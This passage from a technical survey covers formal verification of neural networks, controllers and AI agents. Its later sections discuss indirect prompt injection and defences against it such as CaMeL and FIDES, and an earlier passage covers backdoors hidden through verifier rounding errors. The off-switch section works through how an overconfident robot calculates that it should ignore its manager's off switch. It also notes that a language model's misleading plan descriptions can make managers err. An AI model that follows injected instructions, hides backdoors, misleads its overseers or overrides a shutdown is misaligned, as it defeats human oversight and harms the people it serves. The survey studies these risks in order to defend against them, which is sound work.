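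The main track had 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The α in its name refers to the slopes it tunes automatically, like the one in the limiter example, and the β refers to how it includes splits in the bounds. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Its two developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each answered just under 80%. A simple baseline that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting answered 46%.

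Small networks account for much of the 94%, since nearly a third of the questions are about sentence classifiers with 4,000 parameters. The table shows seven of the 24 problem sets in the main track.

| Networks | Parameters | Time per question | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 100% |
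| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min (average) | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only one pixel change, so the verifier has to check only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude images that a basic method could verify, so the tools would do better on typical images. The traffic-sign figure consists entirely of counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found a misleading change for 36 of the 45 questions, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Two of the three traffic-sign networks still recognise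 more than 95% of German test images correctly.

These results show that verifiers can handle a network as large as many camera networks if the question is narrow enough. Transformers are harder to verify, and the ones in the competition have only two or three layers. A later section covers attempts to verify language models.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

The same function can be easy or hard to verify, depending on how the network computes it. The program ReluSplitter can make a network harder to verify without changing its outputs, by rewriting it so that more of its ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within the input region. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved every problem involving such networks, while several other tools solved fewer than half.

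Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until it gives the right answer for each training image, while certified training also covers a small box around each image. It computes bounds on the outputs for the whole box and adjusts the weights until even the worst output within those bounds gives the right answer. Networks trained this way tend to have fewer ReLUs whose inputs change sign inside a box, so a verifier needs fewer splits.

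It reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and lorries. If each colour value may change by up to 2/255 of its range, which is hard to see, one network classifies 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% stay correctly classified under every such change. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

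A wider version of the 2/255 network is more accurate (85.4%), but the verifier proves a smaller share of images robust (60.3%). It reached its 1,000-second limit on 14% of the images, compared with 7% for the narrower network. The wider network may therefore be just as robust, but nobody can currently prove it within that time, so a designer who needs proofs may have to choose the less accurate network.

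### Local robustness is not correct perception

Most theorems about image networks concern local robustness. They establish that the network gives the same answer for a particular photograph and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount per pixel. They do not establish that a robot's camera network recognises people.

A network that reports "no person" for every image is perfectly robust, but it misses every person. Even if a human has labelled the photograph correctly, the theorem covers only images very close to it. A worker who bends down, turns around or walks into shadow changes the pixels by far more. One set of problems in the competition uses camera movements instead of pixel noise, which seems closer to what a robot needs. But the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, which the warehouse robot covers in five millionths of a second at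 top speed.

A more robust network may not be a safer one. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) summarises a talk in which Tevfik Bultan reported that the accuracy and robustness of medical image classifiers do not always match their risk. A classifier can give stable results on most scans and still miss the tumours that matter most.

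Another, more ambitious problem set adds a second network that draws the images. This generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws the road ahead with a vehicle at that distance. The network under test estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator across a whole range of scenes, a property that matters to a driver. α,β-CROWN resolved 20 of the 21 problems, finding counterexamples for 12 of them.

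The generator then becomes part of the environment model. The proof does not cover fog if the generator never produces images of vehicles in fog, and it is about the wrong requirement if an image shows a vehicle at the wrong distance. The competition's images are also only 32 or 64 pixels wide. For the warehouse robot, a robustness proof can at most supplement the camera network's measured error rate.

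### The controller in its environment

Network verification is more useful for controllers, whose inputs are often a few physical quantities that engineers can specify directly. But a controller's output moves the machine, which changes the controller's next input, and a theorem about the network alone doesn't cover this feedback loop.

Suppose the robot drives down an aisle with its centre x metres to the right of the middle. Every 0.1 s, a small network sets the robot's sideways velocity to u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. The next offset is x + 0.1u, or 0.9x, so the robot steadily approaches the middle.

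Reachability analysis computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system can reach. If the robot starts within 1 m of the middle, interval arithmetic puts u between −1 and 1, and therefore the next offset between −1.1 and 1.1. These bounds are loose because they don't account for the robot steering left when it is on the right. After 50 decisions, or five seconds, the computed limit is 117 m from the middle, although the robot is actually within 6 mm. Linear bounds keep u as an expression in x, and with well-chosen slopes they give the exact limit of 0.9 m after the first decision. Real tools preserve this dependence on x with more elaborate descriptions, such as polynomials with an error interval.

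*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such problems. One of the hardest problems that any tool has verified involves a quadrotor with 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, angle and rotation. Its controller has three layers of 64 neurons and must bring the quadrotor to a given height within five seconds. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and divided the starting region into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting region was 100 times narrower in each varying dimension.

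A spacecraft-docking problem with only four state variables remains unsolved. Its safety limit on speed depends non-linearly on distance, and the set of states CORA computed grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds. Balancing a pole on a cart is also hard because the controller acts every 0.02 s, so errors can build up over 500 steps in ten seconds. CORA could verify it only from a starting region 40% as wide as the original in each dimension. None of the controllers has more than about 1,000 neurons, far fewer than the image networks in VNN-COMP.

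In a simplified version of ACAS X for vertical manoeuvres, the analysis also finds real failures that a theorem about the networks' advice in a single situation would not have revealed. Nine small networks advise a pilot who is already descending. If the pilot always reacts with the middle acceleration allowed, the aircraft stay far enough apart at the two slower initial descent rates but come too close at the two faster ones. If the pilot always chooses the worst allowed acceleration, only the slowest rate is safe.

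Verification results also depend on the model's timing. Three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required range when it updates its output every 0.05 s. A fourth, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously, and in that model the same controller fails. Engineers therefore have to match the model's timing to that of the computer running the controller.

How a controller is trained also affects how quickly it can be verified. For a robot that must drive around an obstacle, researchers trained one controller in the usual way and another on sets of states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

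### Certificates for unlimited time

Reachability analysis usually covers a few seconds, but a warehouse robot needs to avoid the shelves indefinitely. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind. Even approximating the worst output of a small ReLU network is undecidable when its output is repeatedly fed back as input, with no limit on the number of rounds.

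Engineers can still prove particular cases if they find a suitable certificate. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the system can start.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that can follow x.

The system starts where B is at most 0 and the third condition keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For continuous motion, a common version of the third condition requires B to be decreasing wherever it equals 0.

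Suppose the robot starts within 0.5 m of the middle of the aisle and would hit a shelf at 1 m. Then B(x) = |x| − 0.8 is a barrier certificate. It is at most −0.3 at the start and at least 0.2 at the shelves. If |x| is at most 0.8, the next offset is at most 0.72, so B stays negative for all future time. The stopping rule uses the same idea with B = v²/(2b) − d. This function stays constant while the robot brakes, because the braking distance shrinks at the same rate as the distance to the obstacle.

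A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at its goal. It is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. For the aisle, V(x) = |x| works because each decision reduces it by a tenth. To guarantee that the system reaches the goal in the long run, V must also be continuous and its decrease must not shrink to zero before the goal, and both conditions hold here.

Since |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the certificate can itself be a neural network. For more complicated systems, nobody can guess a suitable formula, so researchers train a network to serve as the certificate. They sample states and adjust the weights until the network meets the certificate's conditions at those states. A verifier then combines the certificate, the controller and the system's motion into one large network and searches the whole state space for a violation. If it finds one, the researchers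 add that state to the samples and train again. This process may never succeed, but if it does, nobody has to trust the training, because the verifier has checked the result.

The 2026 competition included two sets of such problems. One contains safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools answered all 12 questions, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The other set concerns a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 80 questions, and no other tool proved any. The networks are tiny, with 275 parameters for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's motion is also computed by a small network trained to imitate the physical equations, so the proof applies to the real equations only if somebody bounds that network's error.

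Extra state variables make verification much harder because a certificate has to hold everywhere. If the verifier divides each variable's range into ten parts, six variables give a million boxes and twelve give a trillion. Good bounds reduce the number of boxes, but it still grows quickly as variables are added.

Systems with random disturbances need a different certificate, such as a non-negative supermartingale. This is a function M that is never negative and whose expected value at the next step is never more than its current value. If M is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the initial value of M. The previous section's alarm for a failing environment model relies on the same theorem.

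Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one decision in ten, and each slip makes its offset 50% larger instead of 10% smaller. The expected value of |x| after the next decision is then 0.9 × 0.9|x| + 0.1 × 1.5|x| = 0.96|x|, so M = |x| is a supermartingale. If the robot starts 10 cm from the middle, the probability that it ever reaches a shelf is at most 10%. The function |x|³ is also a supermartingale, because its expected value falls to 0.9936|x|³, and it gives a limit of 0.1%. Both limits are correct, but the second is 100 times tighter, so finding a good certificate can matter as much as designing the controller.

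### When a "verified" network fails

Most of these proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In exact arithmetic, ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equals x for every x between 0 and 1. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers available near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x away and outputs 0. A theorem about the exact formula can therefore be false for the program that runs.

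An attacker can exploit rounding errors in a verifier. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues used them to hide a backdoor in a network, and a leading complete verifier missed it. That year, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard also found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims about networks that nobody had tampered with. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem for Reluplex. They measured the accumulated rounding error at intervals and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but noted that this did not guarantee correct answers.

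One remedy for rounding errors is to prove a slightly stronger property. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, proving that the exact output stays below 1.499 also proves that the computed output stays below 1.5. This still requires a proof of the 0.001 limit for the software and processor in use, since different programs may add the same numbers in a different order and get different results. Another remedy is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems in C that include the rounding, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The VGG-16 network in the competition has about 800 times as many.

 

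Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, they gained 10 points for each right answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 penalties for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, a new, unfinished verifier, received 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

A clean record is only limited evidence that a tool is sound, because the organisers usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples a network's outputs and reports a property as proved if no sample violates it. Its developer says these results are not sound, yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have better methods for these networks, or it may have a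 bug. The problem set can't show which, because its creators had removed most images with easily found counterexamples.

Two of the problem sets address this weakness. One encodes logic puzzles whose answers the organisers know, and the other contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only penalty came from the second set.

A better approach is for the verifier to produce a proof that a simpler program can check. For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the proof that y never exceeds 1.5 has two cases. If x ≥ 0, then y = x ≤ 1, so a violation would require 1.5 < y ≤ 1, which is impossible. The other case is similar. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a plain contradiction, such as 1.5 < 1. The verifier therefore only has to record how it divided the inputs into cases and the weights for each case. The checker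 confirms that the cases cover every input and adds up the weighted inequalities with exact fractions, so it needs no search and makes no rounding errors.

Omri Isac and colleagues showed in 2022 how a verifier descended from Reluplex can produce such proofs. They can be very long, since Reluplex made 1.5 million splits for a single ACAS Xu property. The organisers of VNN-COMP call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal, so a "proved" result in the competition does not yet come with a proof that others can check. Even a checked proof would apply to the network in exact arithmetic, and the engineer would have to deal with rounding in the deployed program separately.

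Engineers also need to combine a theorem about the network with theorems about the rest of the robot. Daggitt (2026) explains that they can't do all of this in Lean or a similar proof assistant, because writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters may crash the proof assistant. They therefore have to run a separate verifier and import its answer as an assumption, so the combined proof depends on the whole verifier being correct. If the verifier produced a checkable proof, only the checker and the translation between the verifier and the proof assistant would have to be correct.

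## Verifying how an agent chooses goals and plans

A robot that steers and brakes without error can still accept a long delivery with a nearly flat battery, because that mistake happens in the layer that chooses goals and plans. How much engineers can prove about this layer depends on whether its choices come from hand-written rules or from a language model.

### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

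A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its reasons for acting as explicit statements. Its beliefs are statements it treats as true, such as "the battery is low". Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer writes the agent's plans in advance. In Gwendolen, a language for such agents, each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. A delivery robot might have a plan whose trigger is a new goal to deliver a parcel, whose guard is the belief that the battery is at least half full, and whose body is the actions from fetching the parcel to setting it down. When the goal appears, the program looks for a plan with that trigger whose guard holds, and carries out its body.

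Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for agent programs. It runs the agent's actual code, whereas most model checkers analyse a simplified model. The code runs on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to any earlier choice and try another option. The engineer replaces the sensors with a stub that may report any combination of the possible beliefs after each action. AJPF follows every combination and checks a property written in temporal logic, with extra operators for what the agent believes, intends and does.

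In a keynote talk, Louise Dennis illustrates this with an agent that has two rules: it should stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. The checker tries all four combinations of these beliefs to see whether the agent always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle. An error is most likely to appear when the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path, because both rules then apply. Checking larger agents takes far more work. An agent with ten yes-or-no beliefs has about a billion possible sequences of combinations after three actions, although many of these lead to the same state.

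*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) checks the program of a satellite that must take up a position in a formation. The satellite has three thrusters with two fuel lines each, and it can switch lines if one breaks. Without failures, the model checker AJPF explored 33 states in ten seconds. When any of the thrusters could break, it explored 16,609 states in 1 hour 19 minutes. AJPF proved that, if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster.

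This property is weak, since an agent that gave up as soon as a thruster broke would satisfy it. The researchers also proved that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position despite a broken thruster. This proof took seven minutes and covered 2,890 states, but they had to assume that switching fuel lines works, that no failure forces the agent to abort, and that only one particular thruster can break. Including the other two thrusters made the problem too large to set up in reasonable time.

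AJPF also found errors that simulation and testing had missed. For instance, the program had no suitable plan if a thruster was reported broken after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre. The developers added plans for such cases.

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) studies vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle driven by a person. The model checker AJPF took about 12 hours to prove that a vehicle never starts changing lane to join the line unless it believes that the leader has agreed. AJPF can't handle timing, so the researchers built a simpler model of a leader and three followers by hand. On this model, another model checker, Uppaal, took less than three seconds to show that a vehicle that completes the joining procedure does so in 50 to 90 seconds.

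The program verified for normal operation lacks two procedures that a real platoon would need during a communication delay, one of the more likely emergencies. The first would keep the platoon safe during a temporary delay, and the second would break it up if the delay can't be fixed. Adding them makes the program so large that AJPF can't verify any property of it.

### Right choices based on false beliefs

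These proofs show that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues describe the aim as showing that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Like the theorem about braking, such a proof still holds if the robot's camera network misses a worker and the agent drives into them because it believes the aisle is clear.

By adding assumptions, engineers can use proofs about an agent's beliefs to draw conclusions about what actually happens. In another of the 2013 examples, a robot searches a three-by-three grid of rubble for a trapped person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. If its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still, the robot will therefore find the person. It could miss someone who crawls from an unsearched square to one it has already left.

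A cruise-control example shows how such a theorem can be combined with a theorem about motion. Other researchers had proved that a car can't hit the car in front if it accelerates only when the gap satisfies a formula much like the robot's switching rule, and otherwise brakes. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe, even though it also has the goal of driving at the speed limit. To rule out a collision, engineers must also show that the agent brakes whenever the gap is unsafe and that its belief about the gap is correct. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) organises this kind of argument by giving each part of an inspection robot a contract, and uses AJPF to check that the decision-making program fulfils its contract.

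Explicit beliefs also help accident investigators tell whether an agent had a false belief or made a bad decision. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and can explain its choices. If an operator asked why it went to waypoint C instead of B, the rover would answer that its sensors had reported an obstacle on the way to B. The operator could then check the camera image to see whether the obstacle was there.

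### A language model as an arbitrary chooser

A BDI agent can choose only among plans that somebody wrote. Foster points out that an agent built on a language model generates its plans while it runs. Such an agent also has no written guards that a model checker could analyze. Nobody can yet prove that a language model will choose well, for reasons covered in the section on large language models.

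Engineers can avoid this problem with a shield for goals, a small program that permits or refuses each of the model's proposals. The proof makes no assumptions about which actions the model proposes or when, so the guarantee holds even if someone has tricked the model.

Suppose a language model chooses the warehouse robot's next job. The robot can charge, make a short delivery, make a long delivery, or fetch goods from a cold store, which requires a supervisor's permission. Its battery is low, medium or high, and it either has permission or doesn't, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. A short delivery or a trip to the cold store lowers the battery by at most one level, and a long delivery by at most two. With a low battery, the robot can still reach its charger. The designer chooses these rules:

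| Proposed job | Low battery | Medium battery | High battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | permit | permit | permit |
| Short delivery | refuse | permit | permit |
| Long delivery | refuse | refuse | permit |
| Cold store | refuse | permit if authorised | permit if authorised |

The gate permits the proposed job in 14 of the 24 states and sends the robot to charge in the other ten. Another short induction proves that the robot never runs flat in an aisle, whatever jobs are proposed. The robot starts at its charger, and every delivery or cold-store trip that the gate permits leaves the battery at low or above. The gate also permits charging in every state, so the robot always has a safe job available.

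A model checker is useful even for such a small problem, because a plausible gate can be wrong. Suppose the gate refused deliveries only when the battery was low. The checker would find that the robot can charge fully, make a short delivery that leaves the battery at medium, then run out of power during a long one.

The checker would also find that if the supervisor can withdraw permission at any moment, the robot may be inside the cold store without permission even though it had permission when it set off. The designer has to decide whether the rule applies to entering the store or to being inside it. If it applies to being inside, the designer must also set a time limit for the robot to leave once permission is withdrawn.

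Like other shields, the gate doesn't ensure that the robot does any work, because an arbitrary chooser might propose charging forever. To guarantee deliveries, the designer needs either an assumption about the language model or a rule that sometimes overrides it. For example, the gate could start the oldest permitted delivery whenever the model proposes charging while the battery is high.

Over 100 decisions, the model could propose 4^100 different sequences of jobs, but the checker needs to examine only 24 states, because the gate's decision doesn't depend on how the robot reached its current state. Software agents rarely have so few states, because the rules may depend on which files an agent has read and which messages it has sent. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that none of the studies it covered had model-checked agents on realistic long tasks, whose plans may involve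 hundreds of actions.

The gate must also check what a proposal actually involves. If the model describes a trip to block the fire exit as a "short delivery", the gate will permit the trip unless it checks the destination. For the purchasing agent, the gate may need to check where the account number came from as well as where the payment is going.

### Tracking where information came from

A purchasing agent reads emails, invoices and web pages written by strangers. Some may contain instructions that the agent's language model follows as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. Training the model to ignore such instructions reduces the risk but does not guarantee that it will ignore them. Information-flow designs limit what can happen if it follows them.

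CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a manager asks the purchasing agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice:

1. A privileged model, which sees the request but not the invoice, writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
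2. An interpreter runs this program. When it needs the amount and account number, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the invoice but can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security policies and allows or denies the call.

Text in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without access to the invoice. The text could still cause the quarantined model to return a false account number. If a policy requires account numbers to come from the company's register of suppliers, the interpreter will block the payment.

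Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all of the benchmark's prompt injections while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the drop in completed tasks "comparatively modest".

CaMeL completed only 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it without any attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 others, the plan didn't do what the user had asked, which a stronger model might fix. The policies blocked the remaining 26. Because there were no attacks, these blocks stopped legitimate requests without improving security.

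CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, uses a model checker to examine the privileged model's program before it runs. The checker only has to check the plan the model wrote, not every plan it might have written. It can also enforce rules about the whole plan, such as requiring the agent to eventually record every payment it makes. This would catch a plan that omits the recording step, but not a computer crash between making a payment and recording it.

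The researchers tested CaMeLoT on a plan for handling a security alert and on seven versions with deliberate faults, such as isolating a computer from the network without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven faults, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Because the researchers designed the faults to evade CaMeL, the test shows what CaMeLoT adds to CaMeL but not how often such faults occur. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depend on facts unknown until the plan runs, such as who can read a file at that moment. CaMeLoT completed 51 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, about as many as CaMeL.

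An agent could ask its user for approval instead of blocking an action. But in that test, asking whenever CaMeL blocked something would have interrupted more than a quarter of tasks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that such requests can lead to "confirmation fatigue". They designed FIDES to block actions less often.

In FIDES, a planner chooses each step after the previous one, so it can adapt to what it finds. Every piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. After the planner reads untrusted text, its later proposals also count as untrusted, and policies can block any consequential action, such as emailing an outside address. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading them. If the planner needs information about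 the contents, a quarantined model answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer, for example, cannot contain an injected instruction.

With suitable policies enforced, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without enforcement, some attacks succeeded against both planners, and FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, so its variables and labels slightly reduce task completion on their own.

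Information-flow rules don't protect against ordinary mistakes. A planner might order 500 chairs when the manager asked for 50, even if all the data came from trusted sources. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that language models can misinterpret a user's intentions even without an attack.

### Permission rules that engineers can analyse

A spending limit could stop the order for 500 chairs. Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services, lets engineers write such limits as rules outside the agent. Each rule permits or forbids requests based on who is acting, the action, its target, and any further conditions. For example, one rule might permit the purchasing agent to order from approved suppliers, and another might forbid orders above $500 unless a manager has signed them.

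*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. If the engineer forgets to cover some action, the agent can't take it. Errors in rules are more dangerous, because Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error. For example, if the rule about $500 fails because an order has no total, Cedar skips the rule and may allow the order. To catch such mistakes early, Cedar's validator compares the rules with a schema, which lists the types of user, object and action in the application. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes how the validator checks that every attribute a rule mentions is consistent with the schema.

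Engineers can also use a solver to compare two sets of rules by searching for a request that one allows and the other doesn't. If the solver proves that no such request exists, an engineer who has reorganised 300 rules knows that the agent's permissions haven't changed. *Cedar* (2024) also models the Cedar language in Lean and proves important properties of its design. The working version is written in Rust, so these proofs apply to it only if it matches the Lean model.

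Cedar evaluates each request separately, so ten orders of $450 each would pass the $500 rule unless the application keeps a running total and supplies it with every request. How many tasks an agent can still complete depends on the rules. A $500 limit hardly affects an agent that buys stationery but blocks most of the work of an agent that buys forklifts.

AgentSpec, another rule language, checks an agent's actions while the agent runs. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, in tests it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and eliminated all hazardous actions by embodied agents, such as robots. Each rule added only milliseconds. These results are for particular sets of rules and don't show that the rules cover every unsafe action.

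### Checking that a workflow fits together

An agent can obey every permission rule and still follow a plan that can't work. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults in workflows, which are written step-by-step instructions for a language model. A workflow for repairing software might tell the model to find the bug, write a fix and then test it. Each step has a contract that states what must be true before it and what should be true afterwards. Lean then checks that earlier steps provide everything each step needs.

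In one faulty workflow, the step that tested a fix needed details from earlier steps, but each step ran in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see those details. A person reading the instructions could easily miss this problem because the instructions referred to the earlier work as if it were available.

On each of two benchmarks, the researchers used five language models to run three workflows that had passed the check and three that had failed it. On 50 hard software repairs, the passing workflows solved an average of 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the averages were 36.6% and 27.5%. With only six workflows per benchmark, it is hard to know how far these differences would hold for other workflows. The check doesn't block any actions, so its main drawback is that engineers may discard workflows that would sometimes have succeeded.

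Verified workflows often fail because the proof assumes that the language model fulfils the contract of every step. If a workflow has ten steps and the model independently fulfils each contract 95% of the time, it fulfils all ten only about 60% of the time. A language model also wrote the contracts, and human reviewers found mistakes in 36 of the 1,460 conditions they examined. Correcting these mistakes didn't change whether any workflow passed.

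### An agent that is unsure what people want

Contracts and permission rules help only if they state the right requirements. An agent that knows it may have misunderstood what people want has a reason to let them stop it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

Suppose the warehouse robot is considering rearranging the shelves overnight. It estimates a 60% chance that this would be worth +10 to the manager and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. It can go ahead, let the manager decide, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A manager who knows the plan's true value will allow it when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so deferring to that manager has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

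The same reasoning works for any odds and values. If U is the plan's unknown value, deferring to a well-informed manager yields the greater of U and 0. This is always at least as good as going ahead, which yields U, or switching off, which yields 0, so its average value is at least as high too. The robot doesn't need a separate rule to accept being switched off, as long as its goal is what the manager wants and it is unsure what that is.

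This incentive disappears when the robot is certain. If it is sure that the plan is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it defers or not, so even a slight penalty for asking makes it go ahead. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, perhaps because the manager takes time to reply. If the robot gives the plan probability p of being good, deferring gains it 10(1 − p) before that penalty, so it stops asking once p exceeds 99%. That confidence may be justified if the robot has learned the manager's preferences well, but a robot that has learned them badly may be just as confident, and will then carry out a plan worth −10 without asking.

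The robot's incentive to defer also weakens if the manager makes mistakes. Suppose the manager misjudges both good and bad plans with probability e. Ignoring the cost of asking, the robot now expects 10p − 10e from deferring and 20p − 10 from going ahead. It prefers deferring only if e is less than 1 − p, its estimate of the chance that the plan is bad. If the robot is 95% confident that the plan is good and the manager errs 10% of the time, it expects 8.5 from deferring and 9 from going ahead, so it ignores the off switch.

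If the robot's estimates are right, overruling the manager produces better results on average. But an overconfident robot would reach the same conclusion by the same calculation, and the manager may have no way to tell whether the robot is overconfident. The theorem also assumes that the agent calculates expected values and acts on them, and nobody has shown that a language model does this.

A designer can instead make the gate block the rearrangement until the manager has approved that particular plan. The proof then makes no assumptions about how the model chooses, so it holds whether the model is uncertain, overconfident or dishonest. The robot has to wait for approval even when its 99.9% confidence is justified, so the designer might require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

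The gate can't ensure that the manager decides well. If the manager errs 10% of the time, deferring on the original plan is worth 5 instead of 6. If the language model's descriptions of its plans are so misleading that the manager errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth 2, the same as going ahead without asking.

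## Keeping a guarantee while the agent learns or changes itself

A theorem about a neural network applies only to the weights it was proved for, so it doesn't cover the network after further training. Suppose the robot's small steering network sets its sideways velocity to u = a·ReLU(−x) − b·ReLU(x), where x is the robot's offset to the right of the middle of the aisle. With a = b = 1, the barrier certificate |x| − 0.8 proves that a robot starting within 0.5 m of the middle never reaches the shelves at 1 m. If training continues overnight and b drifts to −0.1, each decision moves a robot on the right 1% farther from the middle. A robot that starts 0.5 m to the right then hits the shelf after 70 decisions, or seven seconds.

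### Proofs that survive retraining

The easiest solution is to let learning change only the parts that the proof doesn't depend on, such as the planner behind the robot's stopping rule and job gate. The proof does depend on the camera and steering networks, so this solution keeps them fixed.

Engineers can also prove a theorem about a range of weights. The certificate |x| − 0.8 works for any a and b between 0 and 20, because each decision then multiplies the offset by a number between −1 and 1. If the training program keeps both weights in that range, new versions don't need new proofs. However, the theorem also holds for a network with both weights at 0, which never steers.

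*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) applies this idea to larger networks by replacing each weight with an interval. Wider intervals leave more room for learning but loosen the bounds on the output, so engineers can widen them only as long as the proof still succeeds.

### Reusing the previous proof

If the weights leave the proved range, engineers have to verify the new network. They can save time by reusing the tree of cases the verifier built for the old one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) modifies that tree according to which splits helped, computes new bounds for each case, and splits a case further if its bounds are too loose. The result is as trustworthy as a fresh verification, and in tests the method was roughly two to four times faster. If training changes only the last layer, the verifier can also keep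 all its bounds for the earlier layers.

Some parts of an old proof can't be reused once the network's weights change. For example, a verifier may have found that two ReLUs can never be active together, but new weights can make this possible. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses such findings only between questions about an unchanged network. It also warns that the benefit of reuse depends heavily on the problem.

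A threefold speed-up cuts an hour of verification to 20 minutes, which suits nightly retraining. But a robot that adjusts its weights after every delivery would have to keep driving with the last verified version while the verifier checks a newer one.

### Accepting an update only if it is no worse

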